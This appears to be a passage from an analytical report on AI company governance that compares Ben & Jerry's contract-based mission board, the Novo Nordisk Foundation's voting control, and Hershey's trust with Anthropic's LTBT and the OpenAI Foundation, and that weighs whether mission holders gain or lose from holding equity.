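Since 2000, Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, has had a board with authority over its social mission but no equity. The arrangement worked for about twenty years. Then the board fell out with the company's owner, and by late January 2026 none of the independent directors remained.

Those directors owned no equity, so they weren't mission holders like the LTBT or the OpenAI Foundation. Their special control rights came from a contract.

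### What the 2000 merger agreement gave each side

In April 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever announced an offer for Ben & Jerry's of $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total (Unilever, 2000). It bought the company through an American subsidiary, Conopco, which became the sole shareholder. *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022), a court filing by one of the two founders, includes the full merger agreement as an exhibit.

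The agreement set up a board of eleven: the chief executive, one director named by Conopco, two named by an outside company called Meadowbrook Lane, and a group of seven independent directors called Class I. Every year a majority of the Class I directors nominated people for their seven seats, and Conopco had to elect them. Conopco also had to remove a director if a majority of that director's class asked in writing. It promised not to remove anyone else except its own appointee or a chief executive whose job had ended.

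| Matter | Who decides | Who can sue over it, besides the parties to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and removing independent directors | The independent directors | Anyone on the board just before the breach, or a nominee whom the owner refused to appoint |
| The social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" | Nobody |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board can stop acts that harm the brand's integrity | Nobody |
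| Hiring and dismissing the chief executive | Conopco, after consulting a committee of two directors | Nobody |
| The annual business plan | Conopco, if the two sides can't agree | Nobody |
| Yearly charitable contributions | The agreement sets the amount and the board divides it | Nobody |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Conopco | Nobody |

Conopco and a shell company it had set up for the deal signed the contract with Ben & Jerry's. Once the merger closed, Conopco owned Ben & Jerry's and chose its chief executive, so it controlled the company it had made promises to. To address this, the drafters let individual directors sue to enforce the promises about the board's membership, but not those about the mission and the brand.

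The directors had no special share either. The charter attached to the agreement authorized only common stock, and Conopco owned all of it.

### The West Bank decision and the 2022 settlement

Much of the detail about what followed comes from Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which the company's charitable arm filed jointly with the independent directors and which gives their side. They credit the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory, resisting cheaper ingredients and setting standards that excluded genetically modified ingredients. They also quote Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, on the board's permanence: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

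In July 2020 the board resolved to stop sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories, relying on its authority over the mission. The decision became public in 2021. The directors say Unilever supported it at first. Several American state pension funds sold their Unilever shares or cut their business with the company, and other shareholders sued Unilever for not warning them. According to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*, the judge found that Unilever had no duty to disclose the resolution because it kept operational control over whether to carry it out. The case concerned disclosure and didn't settle what the merger agreement meant, but the finding about operational control was an awkward precedent for the board.

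Unilever ended the boycott in 2022 by selling the brand's rights in the area without the board's consent. The directors sued that July, for themselves and in the name of Ben & Jerry's. They could cite the board's power over licensing and other uses of the trademark, while Unilever could cite its control of finance and operations. More narrowly, Unilever could argue that the wording of the board's veto didn't cover the sale, because the veto applies to acts of the chief executive and Unilever had made the sale itself.

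The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, to give $5 million to organizations the board's chair would choose, and to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers. The terms the directors describe don't include the return of the rights. Through its veto, the board won money and new promises but did not stop the sale. Some of the money is still in dispute.

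### Blocked statements and a new chief executive

The next disputes were about what Ben & Jerry's could say in public. The directors claim that Unilever blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza in December 2023 and three more statements on Gaza over the following six months. They sued again in November 2024, citing the merger agreement and the settlement, which they read as confirming the board's authority over statements about the mission. They say that in January 2025 Unilever also barred a post for Donald Trump's inauguration because it named him.

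Unilever denies censoring the company. Its chief executive told a television interviewer in February 2024 that Ben & Jerry's had an independent board and "sometimes they give their views" (Fortune, 2024). In court, Unilever argued that the parent had ultimate authority and that the mission had to stay nonpartisan, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). The 2000 charter does describe the mission as "progressive, nonpartisan". Nonpartisanship is a fair objection to a post criticizing a president by name, but a much weaker one to a call for a ceasefire. The agreement expressly lets the board stop marketing it dislikes, but to publish a statement the board needs the cooperation of staff who report to the chief executive.

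On March 3, 2025, Unilever told the board that it would replace Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, within days. He had worked there for more than thirty years and had tried to cooperate with the directors. The directors allege that in February 2024 Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice cream business, told Stever to fix his board and said, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily.

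The board could invoke only a right to be consulted in good faith here. The directors say Unilever made its decision before the two-person committee existed and gave them four days to respond. Even if they are correct, proper consultation would only have delayed the change, because Unilever had the final say.

### Magnum's rules on who can be a director

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company on December 6, 2025. It kept 19.9% of the shares, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The merger agreement gave the Ben & Jerry's board no veto over a change of parent. According to the directors' brief, Magnum told investors that Ben & Jerry's governance "will not change as a result of the Demerger".

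Between December 12 and 15, Magnum adopted new by-laws and eligibility rules that limited independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, and required them to sign a new code of conduct. The chair, Anuradha Mittal, had joined the board in 2008, so she lost her seat immediately. The limit also made Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson ineligible. By January 23, six of the eight serving directors had left, and Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

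The directors had also nominated Chris Miller, who used to run the company's social mission work. They say that ter Kulve, by then Magnum's chief executive, called the appointment "excellent news". Days later, they say, Magnum rejected Miller under by-laws it had adopted after his nomination and backdated.

These disputes concern the board's best-protected right, the rule that only the independent directors can choose or remove one another. Magnum argues that it amended the by-laws lawfully and that its rules made directors ineligible rather than removing them. It also calls the changes good governance, and a nine-year limit for independent directors is not unreasonable.

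The directors seem to have the better reading of the contract on the term limit. The promise not to remove them would give them little protection if the owner could write a rule that disqualified them while they were in office. The agreement bars "Ineligible Directors", but it defines them as people on the board in 2000 who acted against the sale. The code of conduct is a closer question, because the agreement required every director to follow Unilever's code. The directors object that Magnum's version would have given the company control over their personal phones and social media.

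### The August 2026 ruling and the new board

On August 21, 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Castel also made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever.

Castel held that the independent directors and the foundation could not sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, without deciding whether Unilever had censored anyone. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes him as acknowledging that the board's authority over parts of the business was "in tension" with the limits on the directors' power to sue. But the agreement listed the board's powers exhaustively, and a right to sue for the company was not among them.

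Magnum had argued that only the chief executive could bring such a case, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). If so, only someone the owner can dismiss could enforce the mission clauses against the owner. The board still has primary responsibility for the mission on paper, but its independent directors can't take the owner to court over it.

Two of the surviving claims are about money due under the 2022 settlement: $2.5 million for Ben & Jerry's and the yearly payments to Canaan Fair Trade. The third challenges the new eligibility rules, which is consistent with the 2000 agreement, under which individual directors can sue over removals. In *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (Mishra, 2026), Magnum stresses that the judge let these claims proceed without ruling on their merits.

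Five days after the decision, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte, who between them have worked on civil rights, free speech and economic equity (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added them improperly. A company spokeswoman replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's "the right governance as per the merger agreement".

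Under the agreement, the independent directors in office choose any new ones. None remained to choose the new directors, though the new directors may well care about the mission. If the former directors win their claim, the court will have to decide what to do about the seats the new directors now hold.

On September 4 Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accuses her of abusive behavior, of appointing friends to the board over independent candidates, and of channeling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer calls this a campaign to intimidate her because of her advocacy for Palestinian rights, and she is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. No court has ruled on either side's accusations, but they illustrate that when a board chooses its own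 successors, an owner with a genuine complaint about a director also has no easy remedy.

### The foundation's money

The merger agreement required Ben & Jerry's to give away $1.1 million a year, adjusted for inflation and sales growth. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, the foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, an average of about $2.8 million a year. But after the first ten years, the payments could stop if the foundation's activities were no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

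In 2025 Unilever ordered an audit of the foundation and withheld most of that year's money. The directors say the auditors found no wrongdoing, although Unilever has not given the directors the report. Magnum then made further funding depend on term limits for the foundation's trustees and restrictions on their criticism of the company. The agreement provides no basis for the term limits but some basis for the restrictions, because it let the board fund the foundation only if its trustees did not disparage Ben & Jerry's.

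The foundation plans to suspend its work on December 31, 2026, unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026), but in August Ben & Jerry's signaled that it intended to replace the foundation. None of the surviving claims concerns the annual funding. The agreement lets the foundation sue only over a single payment of at least $5 million, due when the merger closed.

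### How far the comparison with Anthropic's trust goes

Like the LTBT, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no equity and chose their own successors. But they sat on a subsidiary's board and had authority over its mission and brand, while the owner picked the chief executive and ran the business. In a dispute like the one over Stever, the directors the LTBT elects to Anthropic's own board could make the decision, whereas the Ben & Jerry's board could only ask to be consulted.

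The LTBT also votes its own share. Ben & Jerry's directors could only nominate people and relied on the owner to elect them. When Magnum refused to seat Miller, the directors had no vote and had to go to court. They also had nothing like the LTBT's class vote on harmful charter changes, and a single company that wanted them gone held all the stock.

The case is therefore weak evidence that a board-election right like Class T's would fail under the same pressure. It is better evidence against giving a board duties without the votes to carry them out or the standing to sue over them.

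One of Magnum's methods could still work against Anthropic's trust. Magnum kept the mission clauses but changed the rules on who could serve on the board, and the people entitled to use those clauses lost their seats. Stockholders could remove every Anthropic trustee in the same way if the trust agreement, still unpublished in October 2026, lets them set new eligibility rules for trustees.

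## Novo Nordisk: a foundation with about a quarter of the capital and most of the votes

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charity, owns about 28% of the capital of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, and controls about 77% of its votes. The mission holder therefore has a voting majority of its own, whereas the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's needed the company's owner to elect them. Among foundations that control companies long listed on a stock exchange, the Novo Nordisk Foundation is the closest counterpart to the OpenAI Foundation, whose economic stake is somewhat smaller. In autumn 2025 it used its position to replace most of Novo Nordisk's board.

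### The A shares and B shares

Novo Nordisk has two classes of shares, which earn the same dividend. Each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share of the same nominal value. The B shares trade in Copenhagen and New York. The A shares are unlisted, and all of them belong to Novo Holdings, an investment company that the foundation wholly owns. Novo Nordisk gives these figures for Novo Holdings' stake in November 2024:

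| Shares held | Part of the capital | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 24.07% | 76.02% |
| B shares | 3.98% | 1.26% |
| Total | 28.05% | 77.28% |

Shareholders elect directors by simple majority, so the foundation can fill every shareholder-elected seat. It can't fill the whole board, because Danish law lets employees elect half as many directors as the shareholders do. In 2026 the board had eight directors elected by shareholders and four elected by employees.

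The foundation's votes are less secure against dilution than OpenAI Class N. An A share only has more votes than a B share, so new B shares reduce the foundation's part of the vote. If a is the A shares' fraction of the capital, then

A shares' part of the votes = 10a / (10a + (1 − a)).

The A shares carry more than half of the votes as long as they make up more than 1/11 of the capital, or about 9.1%. The table shows what would happen if the company issued only B shares.

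| New B shares as a fraction of the enlarged company (f) | A shares' part of the capital | A shares' part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.1% | 76.0% |
| 20% | 19.3% | 70.5% |
| 40% | 14.4% | 62.8% |
| 60% | 9.6% | 51.6% |

Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights* (2025) lists about 4.5 billion shares. The company would have to issue another 7.4 billion B shares to bring the A shares down to half the votes. A profitable drug company has little reason to do that, but a company with the same share structure that raised money as AI companies do could reach that point much sooner. After six funding rounds that each sold 15% of the enlarged company, the A shares would carry just under half the votes, and the foundation would keep its majority only because of its few B shares.

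It is harder for the foundation to change the company's articles of association, the Danish equivalent of a charter. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, changes generally need two thirds of the votes cast and two thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, so the foundation can block a change alone but not pass one. If every shareholder attended, it would need support from the holders of about 54% of the remaining capital.

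Dividends on the stake also fund grants. For 2025 the company declared dividends of 11.70 kroner per A or B share. On a 28% holding, that comes to about 14.7 billion kroner, or nearly €2 billion, which Novo Holdings gets without selling shares. The OpenAI Foundation will probably have to sell shares to spend on that scale.

### The rule against selling

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* require its board to block any sale of A shares by Novo Holdings, although company law would allow one. The foundation can never sell Novo Holdings itself, but it may buy and sell B shares freely. The board must also set aside reasonable reserves, partly so that the foundation can buy into future share issues and keep control.

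The one exception covers the situation that OpenAI and Anthropic have faced. The foundation may give up control in a capital increase or a merger if its board considers this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. The Danish foundation authority and two thirds of the foundation's board must agree. Even then, the foundation must try to keep "material influence" over the company.

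The foundation's board can amend the ban on selling by a two-thirds majority, subject to Danish law. Dissolving the foundation or changing its purposes requires a unanimous vote. The board has 6 to 12 members, plus any elected by employees. Those 6 to 12 members serve one-year terms and choose new members by a two-thirds majority. Employee-elected members take no part in the nominations.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes make conflicts between mission and profit less likely than at an AI company. Its first purpose is to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities of Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis, followed by support for medical research, diabetes care in Danish research hospitals, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Defending the business is therefore part of the foundation's mission, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's mission might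 require it to hold the business back.

### How the foundation replaced the board

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy, its weight-loss drug, in 2021 and became Europe's most valuable company. It then lost market share in the United States to Eli Lilly and to cheap copies of Wegovy. By October 2025 its shares had fallen about two thirds from their 2024 peak.

The foundation first pressed that summer for more seats on the board and a faster change of chief executive, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board as an observer, with a full seat planned for 2026. Mike Doustdar, a longtime insider, became chief executive in August and soon announced 9,000 job cuts.

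The two boards then disagreed about who should oversee Doustdar's plans. The company's board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much larger change. On October 21 Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the talks had failed. The chair, Helge Lund, said the directors had taken account of the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" and called a special shareholder meeting. Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors would not stand for election. The foundation prevailed before any vote was held because its majority made the result predictable.

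Only five directors stayed. Four were the employees' representatives, and the fifth was Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings.

Sørensen complained that the old board had been slow to see how the American market was changing and to make management respond. Hipwell and Parker (2025), in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*, quote him as calling this "a huge failure" and describing the dispute as "a matter of speed and scope". The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) added that Doustdar needed directors with new skills at once, rather than at the annual meeting the following March. Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) reports that Lund told shareholders the two sides had also failed to agree on "governance principles", which suggests they disagreed about how far the foundation should direct the company as well as how fast the company should change.

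Some outside investors shared Sørensen's view of the old board. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen quote a portfolio manager at Union Investment, a shareholder, who listed several "strategic missteps", including launching Wegovy without enough manufacturing capacity. The head of a Danish healthcare fund agreed that the board had overseen the company badly.

### The vote and the other shareholders

Shareholders at the November 14 meeting elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair, and two other new directors. Sørensen also remained chair of the foundation, and no one had held both posts before.

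Several large investors did not support the board changes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with 1.79% of the company in June, abstained without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that the pension fund for California's teachers planned to vote against the changes.

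The new board still received more than 90% approval, according to Reuters' *Novo Nordisk chair touts OTC future for Wegovy* (2025). That figure is weak evidence of what other shareholders thought, since the foundation has 77.3% of the votes. If all the others had voted, a 90% result would mean that about 56% of their votes were in favor. If they had cast only half of their votes, the board could have reached 90% with just 22% of those in favor.

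Critics objected mainly to Sørensen's double role. The foundation had described its relationship with the company as "arm's length". An analyst at BMO Capital Markets told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the foundation's votes gave it "carte blanche". Mikael Bak, head of the Danish Shareholders' Association, wanted an independent chair within 18 months. The Union Investment manager thought shareholders might tolerate the arrangement for a while, given the state of the company.

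Sørensen promised to stay no more than two or three years and to look after all shareholders' interests. "I would like to make myself redundant as quickly as possible," he told Reuters, adding that the foundation would return to arm's length once a successor was in place. Other shareholders don't have enough votes to hold him to these promises.

### What has followed in 2026

The foundation has kept part of the bargain so far. After the November meeting, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were independent. Novo Nordisk (2026) reports that the annual meeting on March 26 added three more, making five of eight independent. The meeting also re-elected Sørensen as chair. He chairs the board's nomination committee too, so the foundation's own chair leads the search for directors who are meant to be independent of it. Poul Weihrauch joined as an observer and is due to stand for election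 in 2027, but the company has not named a successor to Sørensen.

The business has recovered somewhat. In November the company raised its 2026 forecast for adjusted sales and operating profit to between a 2% fall and a 2% rise, after earlier warning of falls of up to 6%, and its shares rose 4.5% on the news, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum* reports a 27% rise in adjusted third-quarter operating profit, but including 8.7 billion kroner of write-downs, operating profit fell 9%. Europa Press' *Novo gana un 14% más hasta septiembre y eleva previsiones anuales* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, will leave at the end of December.

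The new board probably deserves little of the credit for this. Doustdar's appointment and the job cuts came before it, and the company attributes part of the improvement to a new pill version of Wegovy. The old board might have had similar results. The foundation's pressure for a new chief executive that summer may have mattered more than the replacement of seven directors in November.

The dispute was entirely about commercial performance. The foundation stepped in because the company was losing sales to a competitor, and an ordinary investor with 77% of the votes might well have done the same. An HSBC analyst compared the foundation to an activist investor. The episode is good evidence that a foundation can use its control of a large listed company quickly and against the wishes of the independent directors, but not that it would make the company give up profits for patients or science,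 because the dispute didn't involve that choice.

The foundation also faced weaker opposition than OpenAI's board did in 2023. The foundation supported the chief executive, the investors who objected could only vote, abstain or sell, and no rival had offered to hire the whole staff. If the foundation had tried to remove a popular chief executive to slow the sale of a profitable drug, it would still have had 77% of the votes, but it might have had much more trouble keeping essential employees.

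### Research on Danish foundation-owned companies

Many Danish companies have an owner similar to Novo Nordisk's, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied such companies for about thirty years.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies with other kinds of owners. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment. Supporters of foundation ownership usually quote the figure from the Danish research that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for forty years, compared with about 10% of others.

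A 2004 study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as the rest. Economists might expect them to earn less, since nobody at the top gets rich from higher profits.

These comparisons have a selection problem. A sample of companies that foundations own today leaves out those that a foundation sold or lost control of in a merger. These are the cases where this form of control failed, which a mission holder would most like to know about. Following companies forward from a fixed date helps, but only for failures after that date.

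Founders also choose which companies to give to foundations, usually late in life, after the company has succeeded. Suppose that 30% of ordinary companies survive their first twenty years and a third of those survive the next twenty, so that 10% reach forty. If foundations only receive companies that are already twenty years old, about 33% of those companies will reach forty even if foundation ownership makes no difference. Comparing companies of the same age removes this effect, but the comparison would still be biased if founders give their strongest companies to foundations and sell the weaker ones.

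Even if foundation-owned companies do survive longer, this would partly reflect the legal rules, since a company whose owner may not sell it is less likely to disappear in a takeover. A company can also last a century while its owner loses interest in the original purpose, which company accounts would not reveal. The research supports the claim that foundation ownership is stable and doesn't obviously harm performance, but it is much weaker evidence on whether foundations protect a mission when doing so is expensive.

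A 2013 study by Thomsen and the law professor Henry Hansmann examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies performed better when there was more "managerial distance", meaning more separation between the foundation's board and the company's. Sørensen's double role reduces that distance. The correlation doesn't establish cause, because a foundation might move closer to a company that is already in trouble, as happened at Novo Nordisk. It still gives some support to the investors who want a separate chair, and some reason to question OpenAI's structure, in which the two boards largely overlap.

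### When the mission holder wants to sell

Hershey, the American chocolate maker, had almost the same division of capital and votes as Novo Nordisk. In 2002 a charitable trust that supported a school for poor children owned about 31% of the company and had about 77% of the votes, through a class of shares with ten votes each. No investor could have forced the trust out, but that summer its own trustees put the company up for sale.

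The trustees had a respectable reason to sell, since more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock and ordinary investment advice would have been to diversify. But the company employed thousands of people in and around Hershey, and many residents feared that a buyer would close factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a state court to stop the sale. The court issued an injunction in early September. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10–7 to abandon the sale, turning down an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing gum company Wrigley.

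Whether Fisher protected the trust's mission is debatable. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated from Hershey's share price that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. On their account, the intervention kept the company in the town at the school's expense. Its defenders can reply that Milton Hershey, who founded the school, the town and the company, meant them to support one another.

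The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles would have barred its board from selling the A shares in this way. At Hershey, the only effective barrier to a sale was a public official who had a legal interest in the charity and, that year, a political interest in the town. California's attorney general could play a similar role if the OpenAI Foundation wanted to give up control.

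## Whether a mission holder is stronger with an economic stake

Hershey's trustees securely controlled the company, but they tried to sell it because too much of their school's money was in its stock. Anthropic's trustees can't have that problem because their one share is worth nothing, but they also can't sell anything to pay for overseeing the company.

### What a stake can buy

A mission holder that doubts what management tells it needs its own lawyers and technical staff. The LTBT can ask Anthropic for resources, but this leaves the company in control of its overseer's budget. Ben & Jerry's Foundation also depended on company funding, and Unilever withheld most of a year's money during a dispute with it. The OpenAI Foundation can use its own assets to pay for advice.

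The need to pay specialists is a good argument for an endowment but a weak one for owning a quarter of the company. Forty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $40 million, which a $1 billion endowment could cover by paying out 4% a year. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $1 billion is about 12 million shares, or 0.07% of the company. The trust could sell them immediately and invest the money elsewhere. Money also helps oversight only if the holder spends it on oversight. The OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in the United States, yet Not For Private Gain found no public sign that its safety committee had its own staff.

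Equity can also bring the right to sue over a PBC's duty to balance profit against other interests. Under § 367 of the Delaware Code, listing a large company lowers the ownership threshold for such suits from 2% of its shares to $2 million worth. For Anthropic, 2% of about 18 billion shares would be 360 million shares, worth $30 billion at the offer price. Now that the company is listed, anyone with at least 24,097 shares at that price can sue. The OpenAI Foundation owns enough stock to meet either threshold. The trust holds a single share, which is too little to meet even the lower one, and the statute makes no exception for a shareholder that elects the board.

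The trust could get around this quite cheaply. Section 367 lets plaintiffs combine their shares, so the trust could sue alongside a sympathetic stockholder who owned enough. It could also hold $2 million of ordinary stock, if its own rules allow that. It would need to buy the stock in advance, because someone who sues on a company's behalf must generally have owned stock when the disputed decision was made.

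The right to sue is also of limited use. Courts defer heavily to directors on the balancing duty. Under § 365, a director with no conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise, so a charter can usually protect that director from paying damages. Investors can also sue under § 367, arguing that the board gave up too much profit. The trust doesn't have to meet § 367's ownership threshold to defend its board seats, because the threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty.

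Owning stock in Anthropic would not solve the problem of who can sue the trustees. The company and some long-term stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company but presumably wouldn't sue lax ones who allow something unsafe but profitable.

An economic stake also leaves a mission holder with something of value if it loses control. In the hypothetical merger described earlier, the trust received $100 for a share that had elected most of the board. If the OpenAI Foundation lost its Class N rights in a takeover, it would still have stock or cash worth about $274 billion at the price OpenAI is now asking, which it could spend on its mission.

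The same wealth makes giving up control more tempting. A bid 30% above the asking price would offer the Foundation another $82 billion for its charitable work, and its directors might sincerely conclude that the money would do more good than the board seats. Nobody can make the LTBT a comparable offer, because Class T has no claim on the sale price.

### A charity that loses money when it says no

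A mission holder with a large stake has a financial reason to approve things it should stop. In its tax filing, the OpenAI Foundation valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares at another $26.8 billion. If its safety committee halted a major release and OpenAI's share price fell by 20%, the equity would lose about $28 billion, more than the $25 billion the Foundation has committed to health and AI resilience.

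The rights to further shares would lose a larger fraction of their value, because a lower price makes the warrant's tenfold threshold harder to reach. Under the option-pricing assumptions used earlier for the warrant, their value would fall by about a quarter to a third, or another $7 billion to $9 billion. At OpenAI's current asking price, the loss on the shares alone would be about $55 billion.

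The Foundation could afford this loss. It has been giving away about $1 billion a year, and it would have well over $100 billion left. The price might also recover, and releasing a dangerous model could do far more damage than delaying it. But these points are less reassuring as the Foundation's grant plans grow, because a director who thinks the grants will save many lives has an unselfish reason to release the model.

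The problem is worse because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Separating the boards would help, but the Foundation's wealth would still depend on the company's share price.

A charity with most of its money in one stock would normally diversify. If the Foundation sold shares at a fair price and invested the proceeds elsewhere, its exposure to OpenAI would fall in proportion to its stake. The table starts from the Foundation's estimated current stake, uses the equity value from the tax filing, and excludes the warrant.

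| Shares sold | Stake left | Loss if OpenAI's price then falls 20% | Other stockholders' votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | $28.0 billion | 85% |
| Half | 11% | $14.0 billion | 75% |
| Nine tenths | 2.2% | $2.8 billion | 68% |

The Foundation would still appoint the whole board in every row, but finding buyers for its shares would be difficult. Half of the stake is worth about $137 billion at the current asking price, more than Anthropic and its selling stockholders raised in the November listing and the private sale combined.

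If the Foundation sold nine tenths of its shares, it would resemble an LTBT with a very large endowment. The sale would therefore remove most of the conflict of interest, but only by moving the Foundation towards control without ownership, which many scholars of company law distrust.

### Controllers who own very little

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* that when a controller holds only a small part of a company's equity, the costs and risks for other investors increase as that stake shrinks.

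The reasoning comes down to one inequality. Let α be the fraction of the company that the controller owns. Suppose a decision gives the controller a private benefit B, such as a contract for a relative's business, and reduces the company's value by L. The controller bears only α × L of that loss, so the decision pays the controller whenever B > α × L, or

L < B / α.

The next table applies this to an invented private benefit of $10 million.

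| Controller's stake (α) | Largest company loss at which the controller still gains |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million |
| 25% | $40 million |
| 10% | $100 million |
| 2% | $500 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |

If a controller can take a $10 million private benefit, cutting their stake from 50% to 25% raises the company loss they would tolerate by $20 million, while for a cut from 2% to 1% the increase is $500 million. The risk therefore grows faster as a controller keeps selling shares. Anthropic's founders, who control the general vote through Class F, are in the range that worries Bebchuk and Kastiel. Each owns about 1.3% of the company, so a founder acting selfishly would gain from taking such a benefit even if it cost Anthropic up to $750 million.

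The LTBT's stake is zero, so the formula sets no limit on the loss. But the formula also assumes that the controller has a private benefit, B, to take. Anthropic's trustees own no stock and are paid only for their time. If B is also zero, the trustees neither gain nor lose from any decision, and the model predicts neither self-dealing nor hard work.

The model also applies to private benefits other than money. A trustee may hope for a job at Anthropic, which one trustee has already taken, or may want to promote friends and favorite causes. Magnum accuses the former chair of the Ben & Jerry's board of the latter, although no court has ruled on this.

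The arithmetic is quite different if the benefit goes to the public. Let M be the dollar value the mission holder places on a safety decision, α its stake in the company, and L the resulting loss in the company's value. If the holder counts only M and its own financial loss, it approves the decision when M > α × L. Suppose a delay would reduce the value of a $1.25 trillion company by 20%, or $250 billion. With a 22% stake, the OpenAI Foundation would lose $55 billion, so it would have to believe that the delay did more good than $55 billion of grants. A trust with no stake would have no such loss to weigh. Indifference to investors' losses is dangerous in a controller who wants to enrich himself, but it is part of the reason for having a mission holder.

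Trustees who ignored investors completely, however, would accept an enormous financial loss for a trivial gain in safety. The LTBT's purpose forbids this by requiring its trustees to consider profit too. But that requirement is a legal duty, not an incentive, and it depends on someone being willing to enforce it.

Fried and Reiter make this objection most directly in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They call people in the trustees' position "agents without principals" and argue that such guardians may do too much as well as too little. In their view, the worst outcome is that guardians harm investors and also defeat their own aims. At Ben & Jerry's, the board tried to stop sales in Israeli settlements, and Unilever responded by giving the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently. At OpenAI, the four directors who dismissed Altman endangered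 the company. Three of them lost their seats, and several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors.

These are only two cases, and Ben & Jerry's had about twenty quiet years before its dispute. It is also debatable how much of the damage at OpenAI came from the directors having no stake and how much from poor preparation. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, the warning is useful because critics of these structures usually worry only that guardians will give in.

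An economic stake would make guardians more reluctant to hurt investors, even when the mission required it. A stake might have made OpenAI's directors prepare more carefully in 2023, but it might also have stopped them from acting, even if they were right to act. Fried and Reiter see more promise in a "kill switch", their name for the stockholder override at Anthropic, though they acknowledge it also makes the trustees less able to pursue their mission.

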